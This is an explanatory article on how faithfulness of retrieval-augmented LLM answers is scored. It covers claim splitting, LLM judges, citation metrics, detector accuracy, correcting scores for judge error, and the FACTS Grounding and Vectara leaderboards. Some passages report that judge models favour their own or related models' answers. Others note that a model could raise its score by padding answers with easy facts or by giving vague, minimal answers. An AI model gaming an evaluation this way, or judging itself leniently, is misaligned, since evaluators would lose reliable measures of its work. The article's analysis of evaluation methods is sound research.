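RT4CHART, by Yu and colleagues, checks every claim twice. A language model first splits the answer into claims without seeing the source, so the source can't influence their wording. Each claim has to make sense on its own and keep details such as negations, quantities and dates. A judge model then compares each claim with short, overlapping passages from the source and labels it supported, contradicted or absent. The judge checks each claim again against the full source.

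In one example, an answer says that verified new users can get a one-time seven-day extension of a free trial. One sentence of the source limits the extension to the free-trial plan, the next requires new users to verify their identity, and a later sentence gives the length of the extension. The first check compares the answer with two-sentence passages and finds no support, because no single passage contains all of this information. The check against the full source corrects the mistake.

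Claim splitting also takes more time and money, because each claim needs its own verdict. In the *MiniCheck* tests, splitting sentences first multiplied time and cost by two to four without consistently improving accuracy. Splitting does help a reader find the error within a sentence, which a single score for the sentence can't do.

### Judging the whole answer

A judge model can also read the source and the whole answer and give one verdict. For a comparison in *LatentAudit*, Yu, Xing and Han (2026) gave GPT-4o a question, the evidence and an answer, and asked, "Is the answer fully supported by the evidence?" The model had to reply "supported" or "unsupported".

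Leaderboards now commonly use language models to judge answers. Tamber and colleagues describe how Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark combined verdicts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which made the result less dependent on one model's mistakes. They give their own judge, FaithJudge, examples of answers about the same source that people have already marked.

A judge model that reads the whole source and answer at once can combine evidence from different pages and detect when accurate statements mislead when taken together. But it may miss a small error in a long answer, and its verdict can depend on the wording of its instructions.

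Since one error is enough to fail an answer, long answers are more likely to fail. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of being faithful, an answer with five claims has a 90% chance of passing, but one with thirty claims has only a 55% chance. The expected share of faithful claims is 98% in both cases.

Evaluators can also choose a rule between these two. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) fail an answer if the share of its fragments flagged as hallucinated exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of zero, any flagged fragment fails the answer. At 10%, one flagged fragment fails an answer with five fragments but not one with thirty, even if it contains the same invented dose in both.

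### How splitting and length change the score

In some tools, "faithfulness" refers to a much weaker test. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, an evaluation tool whose faithfulness score counts only contradictions as errors. Answers based on retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while answers written without passages scored 0.978 because they had nothing to contradict.

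The table applies three scoring rules to the insomnia answer and to edited versions of it. Every claim is judged correctly, so the scores differ only because of the rules and the edits. The added facts are that the adults had insomnia, that there was a control group and that the comparison came after eight weeks.

| Version of the answer | Supported claims | Claims that don't contradict the document | Whole answer |
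|---|---|---|---|
| Original, treated as four claims | 1/4 = 25% | 3/4 = 75% | Fail (0) |
| Original, treated as five claims | 2/5 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% | Fail (0) |
| Five claims, with 43 corrected to 34 | 3/5 = 60% | 5/5 = 100% | Fail (0) |
| Five claims plus three true facts | 5/8 = 63% | 7/8 = 88% | Fail (0) |
| First sentence only | 1/1 = 100% | 1/1 = 100% | Pass (1) |

The first two rows differ only in how the software splits the last sentence, so two tools can give the same answer different scores even if they label every fact the same way.

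Adding three true facts raises the share of supported claims slightly more than correcting the trial's main result does. A model could improve its score by padding its answers with easy facts from the document, or by writing almost nothing, as in the last row. Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore measures whether the facts in an answer are right, but not whether the answer leaves out facts it should contain.

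### Reading the model's internal activity

The methods above need only the text. Others use the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it writes. These may differ depending on whether the model is drawing on the source or making something up.

Yu, Xing and Han compare the activations with the source directly. Their software records activations from the middle and later layers of the model while it writes the answer, and averages them into one list of numbers, a. A separate model turns the retrieved passages into another list, s, which the software converts to the same length. It then calculates the *Mahalanobis distance* between them:

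D = √[(a − s)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − s)]

The matrix Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. Dividing by it makes unusual differences count more. For example, if one number typically varies by 10 and another by 1, a gap of 5 is unusual only for the second. The software flags an answer if D exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using 200 labelled examples.

The check takes under a millisecond, compared with about five seconds for GPT-4o as a judge. But it requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on models that companies offer only through an online service. It also gives one number for the whole answer and doesn't locate the error. The method had the most difficulty telling faithful answers from answers that the source only partly supports. The insomnia answer is one of these, since it stays on the subject and gets some of the facts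 right.

Hu and colleagues use activity inside the model to trace which earlier pieces of text contributed to each fragment of the answer. Hallucinated fragments tended to depend more on what the model had just written and less on the source. A version of AlignScore retrained for this purpose then classifies each fragment using the pieces of text that contributed most to it.

### Scoring citations

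Many tools add citations so that users can check an answer. This raises two further questions: whether the cited passages support each statement, and whether each citation is useful. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined a measure for each and had people apply them to four search tools:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / statements that need support

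citation precision = (F + P) / N

Here N is the number of citations, and F is the number that fully support their statement alone. P is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Recall here does not measure how much of the document the answer covers. Liu and colleagues require support for every statement about the world, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic". They combine precision and recall with the same F1 formula that ROUGE uses.

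Suppose the insomnia answer cites the document's first sentence for the enrolment, the second for the extra sleep and the third for the withdrawals, and cites nothing for the approval in Europe. Only the first of the four statements has full support, so recall is 1/4, or 25%. Only one of the three citations counts, so precision is 1/3, or 33%, and F1 is 29%. The third citation confirms that two participants withdrew, but it gets no credit because nothing supports the reason the answer gives.

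These rules can handle a statement that needs several passages. If an answer says that a trial of 120 adults found 34 minutes of extra sleep and cites the first two sentences, each citation supports part of the statement and together they support all of it. Both citations therefore count, and recall and precision are both 100%.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated these measures with an entailment model. To measure recall, their software joins all the passages cited for a statement and checks whether they entail it. To measure precision, it checks each citation separately. A citation fails if the joined passages don't entail the statement, or if the citation is irrelevant, meaning that it doesn't entail the statement alone and the other citations still do.

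This rule can reject reasonable citations. Suppose a statement gives both the extra sleep and the number of withdrawals. One citation points to a summary that contains both facts, and another points to a table that lists only the withdrawals. The software counts the second citation as irrelevant, although a reader might want to check the table. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a similar case and argues for checking citations against single claims instead of whole sentences. It also warns that the joined passages can be too long for the entailment model, which may then miss evidence. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* also scores citations claim by claim and extends the method to images, audio and video.

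A poor answer can easily get a good citation score. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the top search result as its answer and cited it. Its citation scores were almost perfect, because a passage always supports itself. Replies cut to the passage's first two sentences scored just as well, although they often left out information that the question asked for.

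## How well automatic scores agree with human marks

A program that scores faithfulness can fail a faithful answer or pass an unfaithful one. Researchers measure how often it makes each mistake by running it on answers that people have already marked. *Sensitivity* is the share of faithful answers that the program passes, and *specificity* is the share of unfaithful answers that it fails. (Some papers swap the terms because they treat errors as the thing to detect.) *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two. A program that passes every answer has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

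### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues tested trained detectors and judge models on FaithBench's deliberately difficult summaries, counting only the summaries that human markers had labelled consistent or unwanted. The detectors did little better than chance on whole summaries. The judge models did better but still got about a third of their verdicts wrong.

To grade one of the ten summaries of a passage, FaithJudge gives the judge the other nine, along with the words that people highlighted in them, the related parts of the passage and the labels. The judge then assesses whether the tenth summary is faithful.

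| Method | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
|---|---|
| AlignScore (large), detector | 50.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, detector | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, detector | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, unaided judge | 65.9% |
| o3-mini, unaided judge | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o with FaithJudge | 79.5% |
| o3-mini with FaithJudge | 84.0% |

The marked examples show the judge which details of a passage are easy to get wrong. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, a news article describes paraxylene as "reportedly carcinogenic" and reports that the authorities had planned a factory for Xiamen before moving the project elsewhere. A summary by Grok 3 dropped the word "reportedly" and stated that the factory itself had moved from Xiamen. FaithJudge flagged both changes.

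With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). It flagged 349 summaries across these two groups, fewer than the 396 with hallucinations, so it somewhat undercounts errors. It passed 50 of the 84 summaries labeled as having benign additions, a category on which people also disagree.

The table probably makes the detectors look worse than they are. FaithBench's passages were selected partly with HHEM, so the set contains many summaries that are difficult for it. HHEM also did better, at 66.7%, when the researchers split the summaries into claims first. On RAGTruth's news summaries, which were not chosen for difficulty, Bespoke-MiniCheck reached 79.4% and an unaided GPT-4o 82.6%. Marked examples help less on easier material. They raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4% on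 RAGTruth's answers to questions, and from 65.2% to 77.6% on FaithBench with benign and questionable additions counted as errors.

A serious limitation of FaithJudge is that people must already have marked other answers about the same source. It therefore suits a leaderboard, where every model summarises the same passages, but it can't check answers about a contract someone has just uploaded.

### Long sources and unreliable labels

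TRIVIA+, which Chen and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, tests scoring programs on longer sources. Its questions come from five existing collections, and three models answered them from the supplied text. The researchers kept questions on which the largest model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, so as to find more errors for the same amount of marking. About 35% of the answers contain a hallucination.

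Chen and colleagues compared several methods for detecting hallucinated answers with a basic judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a fixed set of instructions and no examples. The methods included Mistral 7B, a small model that they trained on human labels, and SelfCheckGPT, which has a model answer the question several more times and checks whether the answers agree. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that are faulty with the share of faulty answers that the method flags.

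| Method | All sources | Under 1,000 characters | Over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic judge | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.621 |
| Judge with three marked examples | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.594 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.675 | 0.739 | 0.508 |
| Judge with machine-improved instructions | 0.670 | 0.701 | 0.535 |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.725 | 0.504 |

The basic judge did at least as well as the specialised methods overall, and it held up best on long sources. However, 40% of the answers it flagged were faithful, and it missed 18% of the faulty ones. A program that flagged every answer would score about 0.52, and all of these methods score closer to that than to a perfect 1. The trained model did beat the judge on RAGTruth's answers to questions, scoring 0.671 to the judge's 0.617.

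Five thousand characters is about two pages, so the drop on long sources suggests that automatic scores may be unreliable for answers about a ninety-page report. ReDeEP, a method that uses a model's internal activity, could not process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ responses because the sources were too long.

A detector's score also depends on the kind of error in the test. The trained model scored 0.996 on HaluEval, an older collection whose makers instructed GPT-3.5 to write wrong answers. Errors a model makes on request are evidently much easier to spot than those it makes by accident, so a near-perfect score on them is little evidence of how well a detector will work on real answers.

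Chen and colleagues also measured how wrong labels affect a judge's score. They replaced the human labels in the test with the basic judge's verdicts, which were right about 75% of the time. The judge with three marked examples scored 0.929 against these verdicts, compared with 0.692 against the human labels. The two judges are nearly the same program, so they make the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counted as a success. When the researchers instead flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the same judge's score fell to 0.613. An evaluator who validates one language model against another's labels may therefore be measuring how alike the two models are.

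Human labels have errors too. In this project, a single marker was right about 77% of the time, and two markers who agreed were right 89% of the time.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Many leaderboards use a company's model to judge that company's other models. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues found that judge models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. This doesn't prove bias, since a model's own answers may actually be better.

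A judge can also prefer its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having judges compare their own inferior answers with better ones, then replacing each inferior answer with an equally inferior one by another model. On reading questions, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers a 30.0% chance of winning on average, 6.5 points lower than it gave other models' wrong answers. On general requests, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance, 22.9 points higher than it gave other models' inferior answers. When the researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

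Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied yes-or-no verdicts on single answers, the kind that faithfulness judges usually give. They used requirements that ordinary software can check, such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve judges were more likely to wrongly pass their own failures than those of unrelated models, though the difference was statistically clear for only two. The bias was stronger when judges assessed computer code. On a medical benchmark, where the requirements are partly a matter of opinion, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

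Judges may also favour related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families choose between pairs of answers, with no model judging its own. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. Accounting for human verdicts on quality did not shrink the effect. Familiar wording may explain part of it. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

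A summary's length and position can influence a judge more than whether the judge wrote it. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found no sign that GPT-OSS-120B preferred its own news summaries, though it was the only model they could test for this. The longer of two summaries won 74% of the decided comparisons, and 57% after the researchers forced the summaries to a set length. Order can't affect a judge that sees one answer at a time, but when judges compared two summaries, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout.

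These four studies looked at quality or correctness, and none tested whether answers were faithful to a document. Tamber and colleagues tested this by having three models use FaithJudge to grade one another's answers on the same 511 tasks. The table shows how many answers each judge labelled as hallucinated.

| Answers by | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
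|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself first. A judge's strictness affected scores much more than any preference for its own answers. The hallucination rate for o3-mini was 6%, 13% or 18%, depending on which model did the judging. On this evidence, self-preference could explain a leaderboard lead of a few points, but not one of twenty points. Because judges differ in strictness, it is unwise to compare rates from different judges.

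### The judges behind the FACTS scores

The second version of FACTS Grounding, which Cheng and colleagues released in December 2025, averages the scores of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Before choosing them, the researchers tested 13 combinations of judge and instructions against human ratings of 320 answers. They published only percentages, but the precision and recall figures imply that people rated 252 answers as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. The counts in this table are derived from those figures, and the first row is a calculation for comparison.

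| Judge | Grounded answers passed (of 252) | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "grounded" | 252 | 0 | 78.75% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old instructions | 249 | 10 | 80.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions | 210 | 33 | 75.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5, new instructions | 183 | 46 | 71.6% | 65.2% |

Both of the chosen judges were right less often than a rule that passes every answer. That rule has high accuracy only because most answers are grounded, and it finds no errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of all the combinations, but it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers.

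Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers. This gives both groups equal weight, although there are almost four times as many grounded answers. GPT-5 flagged 115 answers as ungrounded and was right about 46 of them, a precision of 40%. It caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded answers, a recall of 68%. Its F1 is 50.3% for ungrounded answers and 80.1% for grounded ones, which average to 65.2%. The rule that passes everything gets 88.1% for grounded answers and zero for ungrounded ones, which average to about 44%.

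The judges selected by macro-F1 are more useful but still weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the ungrounded answers, and GPT-5 missed about a third. In an earlier test on 402 other answers, the three judges in the first version missed between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded ones, so the newer models are not obviously better at catching them.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can correct the score. Let t be the true share of grounded answers. The judge passes some answers correctly and others by mistake, so the share it passes is:

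observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models used as judges. They point out that an uncorrected score is too high for weak models, because the judge passes many of their errors, and too low for strong ones, because the judge fails many of their good answers.

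The FACTS table shows how large this effect could be. If the two judges made mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard as on the 320 answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass 83.3% of a faultless model's answers and GPT-5 would pass 72.6%, an average of about 78%. If every answer contained an error, they would still pass 51.5% and 32.4% respectively, an average of about 42%. Scores would therefore span 36 points, and a real improvement of 10 points would raise the score by only 3.6. Scores would be too high for models whose true rate of faithful answers was below about 66% and too low for those above it.

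These figures are calculated from the table, and Cheng and colleagues do not report them. They also apply to scores before the judges disqualify unhelpful answers, a step that lowers the published results.

One leaderboard result gives good reason to doubt that the judges' error rates apply to every model. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 29.3%, well below the calculated minimum of 42%. Disqualified answers may explain some of the difference, but in the first version they lowered scores by only 1 to 5 points. More likely, the judges catch a larger share of o4-mini's errors than of those in the 320 answers. An answer with six invented facts gives a judge more chances to notice an error than an answer with a single subtle one. Error rates could also change with document length or when a judge grades a related model.

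*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between them. On biology exam questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. The judge was reasonably good at telling Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones (sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38) but almost useless on Gemma's (0.09). The correction formula divides by this quantity, so a small value greatly magnifies the effect of any mismatch in the error rates.

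Even if the error rates carry over, the correction is imprecise when people have marked few answers. Suppose GPT-5 passes 60% of a model's answers. With the error rates from the FACTS table, the formula gives a true rate of 69%. Under the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the 95% confidence interval is about 13 points either way, however many answers GPT-5 judges, because the estimates of its sensitivity and specificity come from only 320 marked answers. A better judge needs fewer human marks. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and an observed rate of 30%, about 200 marked answers can bring the full width of the interval below 10 points.

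### Which scores can still be used

A judge's mistakes usually distort rankings less than percentages. If a judge does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model, a model with more faithful answers will still get a higher score. The three judges in Tamber and colleagues' test disagreed widely about how many answers were hallucinated, but all ranked Llama 4 Maverick last, and their rankings differed only in the order of the other two models.

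The quality of the scorer still matters. Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten FaithBench models by human labels and compared the result with two automatic rankings. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put 6 in the wrong order and the HHEM leaderboard put 16, compared with about 22 for a random ranking. HHEM may have done worse partly because its leaderboard covers many more articles than the 75 in FaithBench.

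A large gap between two models' scores is more trustworthy than a small one. A lead of two or three points could come from chance, a judge related to one of the models, or slight differences in the kinds of errors the models make. A lead of twenty points is hard to explain in these ways if the judge works reasonably well on both models. That condition is necessary because a gap of 12.7 points in the biology example was in the wrong direction.

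The best way to check the condition is to have people mark a random sample of answers from each model in the comparison. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when they are low or differ between models. The sample can also correct the score directly, with a method called PPI++:

corrected rate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate in the sample)

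When the judge is poor, the weight λ shrinks towards zero, so the result depends almost entirely on the human marks. In Fiedler's biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

An evaluator who wants one model's true rate may get a better estimate from human ratings alone than by using a judge as weak as those in the FACTS table. If all 320 human ratings had covered a random sample of one model's answers, they would have given its rate to within about 5 points.

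## How models score on fixed sets of documents

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same documents and requests and grades the answers the same way. New results for two large benchmarks came out in late 2025, and a different model led each one. On FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues reported in December 2025 that 74.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers passed, ahead of GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. On Vectara's leaderboard, the small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries, compared with 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and more than 10% for GPT-5. The companies have since released newer models, so these figures are more useful for understanding how the benchmarks behave than for choosing a model now.

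### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding has 1,719 prompts, each with three parts: an instruction to use only the supplied document, a document from the web, and a request that calls for a fairly long answer. In one prompt, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how these robots work and what they mean for the people who do the job now. In another, the user asks what a court concluded about medical marijuana prosecutions. Some instructions also set a format, such as headed sections with exactly three bullet points each.

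According to Jacovi and colleagues, 29% of the prompts are about medical documents, 22% legal, 19% technology, 18% finance and 11% retail. About a third ask the model to find facts, and slightly fewer ask it to find and summarise them. The rest include comparisons, explanations and lists of pros and cons. The prompt writers avoided anything that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, and the researchers removed PDF files whose scanned text was unreadable. The documents average 2,500 tokens, about four pages, and the longest has 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words.

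Google published 860 test prompts and kept another 859 private so that companies could not train models on all of them. Kaggle, Google's data science platform, keeps the private prompts and runs the tests, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). The documents were already on the web, so models may have seen them in training. Jacovi and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the requests are new and all the leading models trained on large amounts of web text. However, a model that remembers a document could answer partly from memory and still pass, since the judges check only whether the answer agrees with the document.

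An answer passes only if the document supports every claim in it. The table gives the scores from December 2025, averaged across the two error-prone judges described in the previous section.

| Model | FACTS Grounding score (%) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | ±2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | ±2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | ±2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | ±2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | ±3.3 |
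| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8 | ±2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | ±2.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 | ±2.3 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 | ±2.4 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | ±2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | ±2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | ±2.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 | ±2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 | ±2.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | ±3.0 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, about as wide as chance alone would produce with 1,719 prompts, so they allow little for errors by the judges. Even with margins this narrow, the models in second, third and fourth place are too close to separate. Two of those three, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, are also the judges, and a preference for their own answers could explain some of their seven- or eight-point lead over Claude 4.5 Opus.

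Newer models do not always score higher on faithfulness. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. It also did worse on the same suite's tests of memory and web search, so the cause may be something general, such as the settings used, rather than a problem with reading documents.

### Disqualifying evasive answers

A rule that fails an answer for a single unsupported claim rewards models for making few claims. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report full of statistics and case studies. The model replies that wind energy is renewable and clean, "but it has some challenges too". The report supports this, so the reply passes the grounding check. A detailed answer on costs, suitable locations and harm to wildlife would help the user far more, but it would fail if one of its figures was wrong.

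The judges also decide whether each answer adequately addresses the request. If it doesn't, it fails even if it is fully grounded. A refusal should fail for the same reason. In the first version of the benchmark, which used three judges, this step changed which model ranked first. Gemini 1.5 Flash led with 85.8% before disqualifications but dropped to 82.9%, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash at 83.6%.

The check probably catches only the emptiest answers. Jacovi and colleagues tested their three judges on 450 answers that already had correct labels, and the judges appear to have missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the inadequate ones. The paper doesn't specify which kind of mistake each rate measures, but if the judges had instead rejected that many good answers, scores would have fallen much further than they did. An answer was disqualified only if all three judges rejected it, so the rule could have caught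 at most 19% of the inadequate answers in that test. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule to keep the benchmark focused on grounding. As a result, a model can still raise its score by leaving out difficult details, as long as its answer isn't obviously vague.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara tests models on one task, summarising an article. Its current collection has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance, sport and technology. The prompt tells the model to use only the article, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary to at most 20% of the article's length. If the article is unreadable or doesn't contain enough to summarise, the model should reply with a set sentence saying that it can't summarise it.

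HHEM grades the summaries. Refusals lower a model's answer rate but don't raise its hallucination rate. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models at launch included only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first, with versions of Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 close behind. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, missed the top 25. Vectara also named Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 as having rates above 10%. Because the test uses so many articles, the margin of error is small, at about 0.4 percentage points for Flash-Lite and 0.8 for Gemini 3 Pro, assuming that HHEM's classifications are correct.

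The previous version of the leaderboard had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models. The top five had rates between 0.6% and 0.9% in a copy from August 2025 held by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. That version had about 1,000 articles, so first and fifth place were about three summaries apart. Vectara made the new collection longer and harder, but it also changed the prompt and moved to a newer version of HHEM, so the rise in rates doesn't come from the articles alone.

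Vectara benefits from high hallucination rates because it sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations. Its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering both to readers. The company also had its own model, Mockingbird 2 Echo, in fifth place on the old leaderboard. This doesn't mean the results are wrong, but outsiders can't easily check them because the articles are not public. Google has a similar conflict of interest with FACTS Grounding, where its own models took three of the top four places, although anyone can repeat the test on the public half of the prompts.

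### Why the leaderboards have different leaders

The two lists differ partly because they cover different models. The FACTS table from December 2025 includes only models that companies offer as an online service, and none of the four that Vectara named as its leaders. One of those four, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, does have an earlier FACTS score. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists it at 84.1%, close behind Gemini 2.5 Flash (85.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (87.8%). Flash-Lite therefore seems to do well on both benchmarks, but it is still unclear why GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro do well on only one.

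#### Refusals

Refusals can't explain most of the gap. Suppose Flash-Lite declined 5% of the articles, the most Vectara allows for models in its chart, and would have hallucinated on every one. Its rate would then rise from 3.3% to about 8.1%, still well below Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%.

Counting refusals can greatly change the scores of models that decline more often. On the old leaderboard, Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% but answered only 89.5% of the time, so it would have produced about 885 passing summaries from 1,000 articles. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had a rate of 0.7% and never declined, would have produced 993. The two models are 0.4 points apart if refusals are ignored, but more than ten points apart if a refusal counts as a failure, as it should on FACTS Grounding.

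#### Answer length

Longer answers contain more claims and so have more chances to fail. This applies to both benchmarks, so a model that always wrote long answers would do worse on both. Length could explain the difference only if a model wrote unusually long summaries for Vectara but answers of ordinary length for FACTS.

Shorter summaries carry less risk on Vectara's leaderboard. The prompt sets a maximum length but no minimum, and HHEM doesn't check whether a summary covers the important points. The vague sentence about wind energy would count as a good summary. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, so readers can check whether a model with a low hallucination rate also writes short summaries. On the old leaderboard, the model with the lowest hallucination rate wrote the longest summaries of the top five, at 87 words on average, so its rank wasn't due to brevity.

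#### The task

A model could answer questions well but summarise poorly. Vectara's instruction not to infer anything may also penalise models that connect facts, even when the result is faithful, as with George Harrison's age. Many FACTS requests, such as the question about what window-cleaning robots mean for workers, reward models for connecting facts.

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the others that Vectara singled out are mostly *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The evidence on whether reasoning makes models less faithful is mixed. On FACTS Grounding, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini came last, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, came first. On Vectara's old leaderboard, o3-mini tied for third place with a rate of 0.8%, even when set to reason at length. If reasoning does reduce faithfulness, it seems to do so only on some material or in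 some models.

#### The grader

Changing the grader can change scores a lot. The second version of FACTS Grounding uses the same prompts as the first, but has new judges and gives them slightly different instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 87.8% on the LLM Stats page, which probably reflects the first set of judges, and 74.2% in the December table. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 85.3% to 69.9%. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro score is for a preview version, so the model may also have changed a little, but the new judges are the more likely cause of such similar drops.

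Judges also score the same answers differently. In the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 75.1% of o1-mini's answers to the private prompts and GPT-4o passed 51.3%. Their rankings differed much less than their percentages. On those prompts, all three judges ranked the same five models in the top five and OpenAI's two o1 models in the last two places.

That agreement is between language models used as judges, though, and HHEM is a different kind of grader. Tamber and colleagues built a second leaderboard for Vectara because of the limitations of detectors like HHEM. It uses FaithJudge and includes more kinds of task. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 12.5% for o3-mini on this leaderboard, about 15 times its rate on the old HHEM leaderboard at the same reasoning setting. FaithJudge and FACTS Grounding both place Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro well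 ahead of GPT-4.1, with FaithJudge hallucination rates of 6.3%, 6.7% and 11.9% respectively.

The grader and the task are therefore the most likely reasons for the different results, but Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding differ in both, so these comparisons can't show how much each contributed. Running the FACTS judges on Vectara's summaries, or HHEM on the FACTS answers, would show this. Until someone does this, GPT-5's results are best read as two separate findings. It did well when two language models, one of which was GPT-5 itself, graded its answers to requests about short documents, and less well when HHEM graded its summaries of articles.

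### Longer and harder documents

Vectara labelled about half of its articles as low complexity and half as high. The low-complexity articles include a personal account of panic attacks, while the high-complexity ones include a passage from a technical manual that explains how the voltages on sixteen pins of a chip determine the order in which a device tries to start up. Models consistently hallucinated more often on the complex articles. The manual shows why this could happen, since it refers the reader to several tables and a small change in a pin number makes a sentence wrong.

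Hallucination rates also tended to rise with article length, which may be partly because longer articles allow longer summaries. A summary can be up to 20% of the article's length, so the limit is 100 words for a 500-word article and 2,000 words for a 10,000-word article. A longer summary makes more claims, so it is more likely to contain at least one error even if the model is just as accurate on each claim. HHEM may also make more mistakes on long texts, as other automatic graders do.

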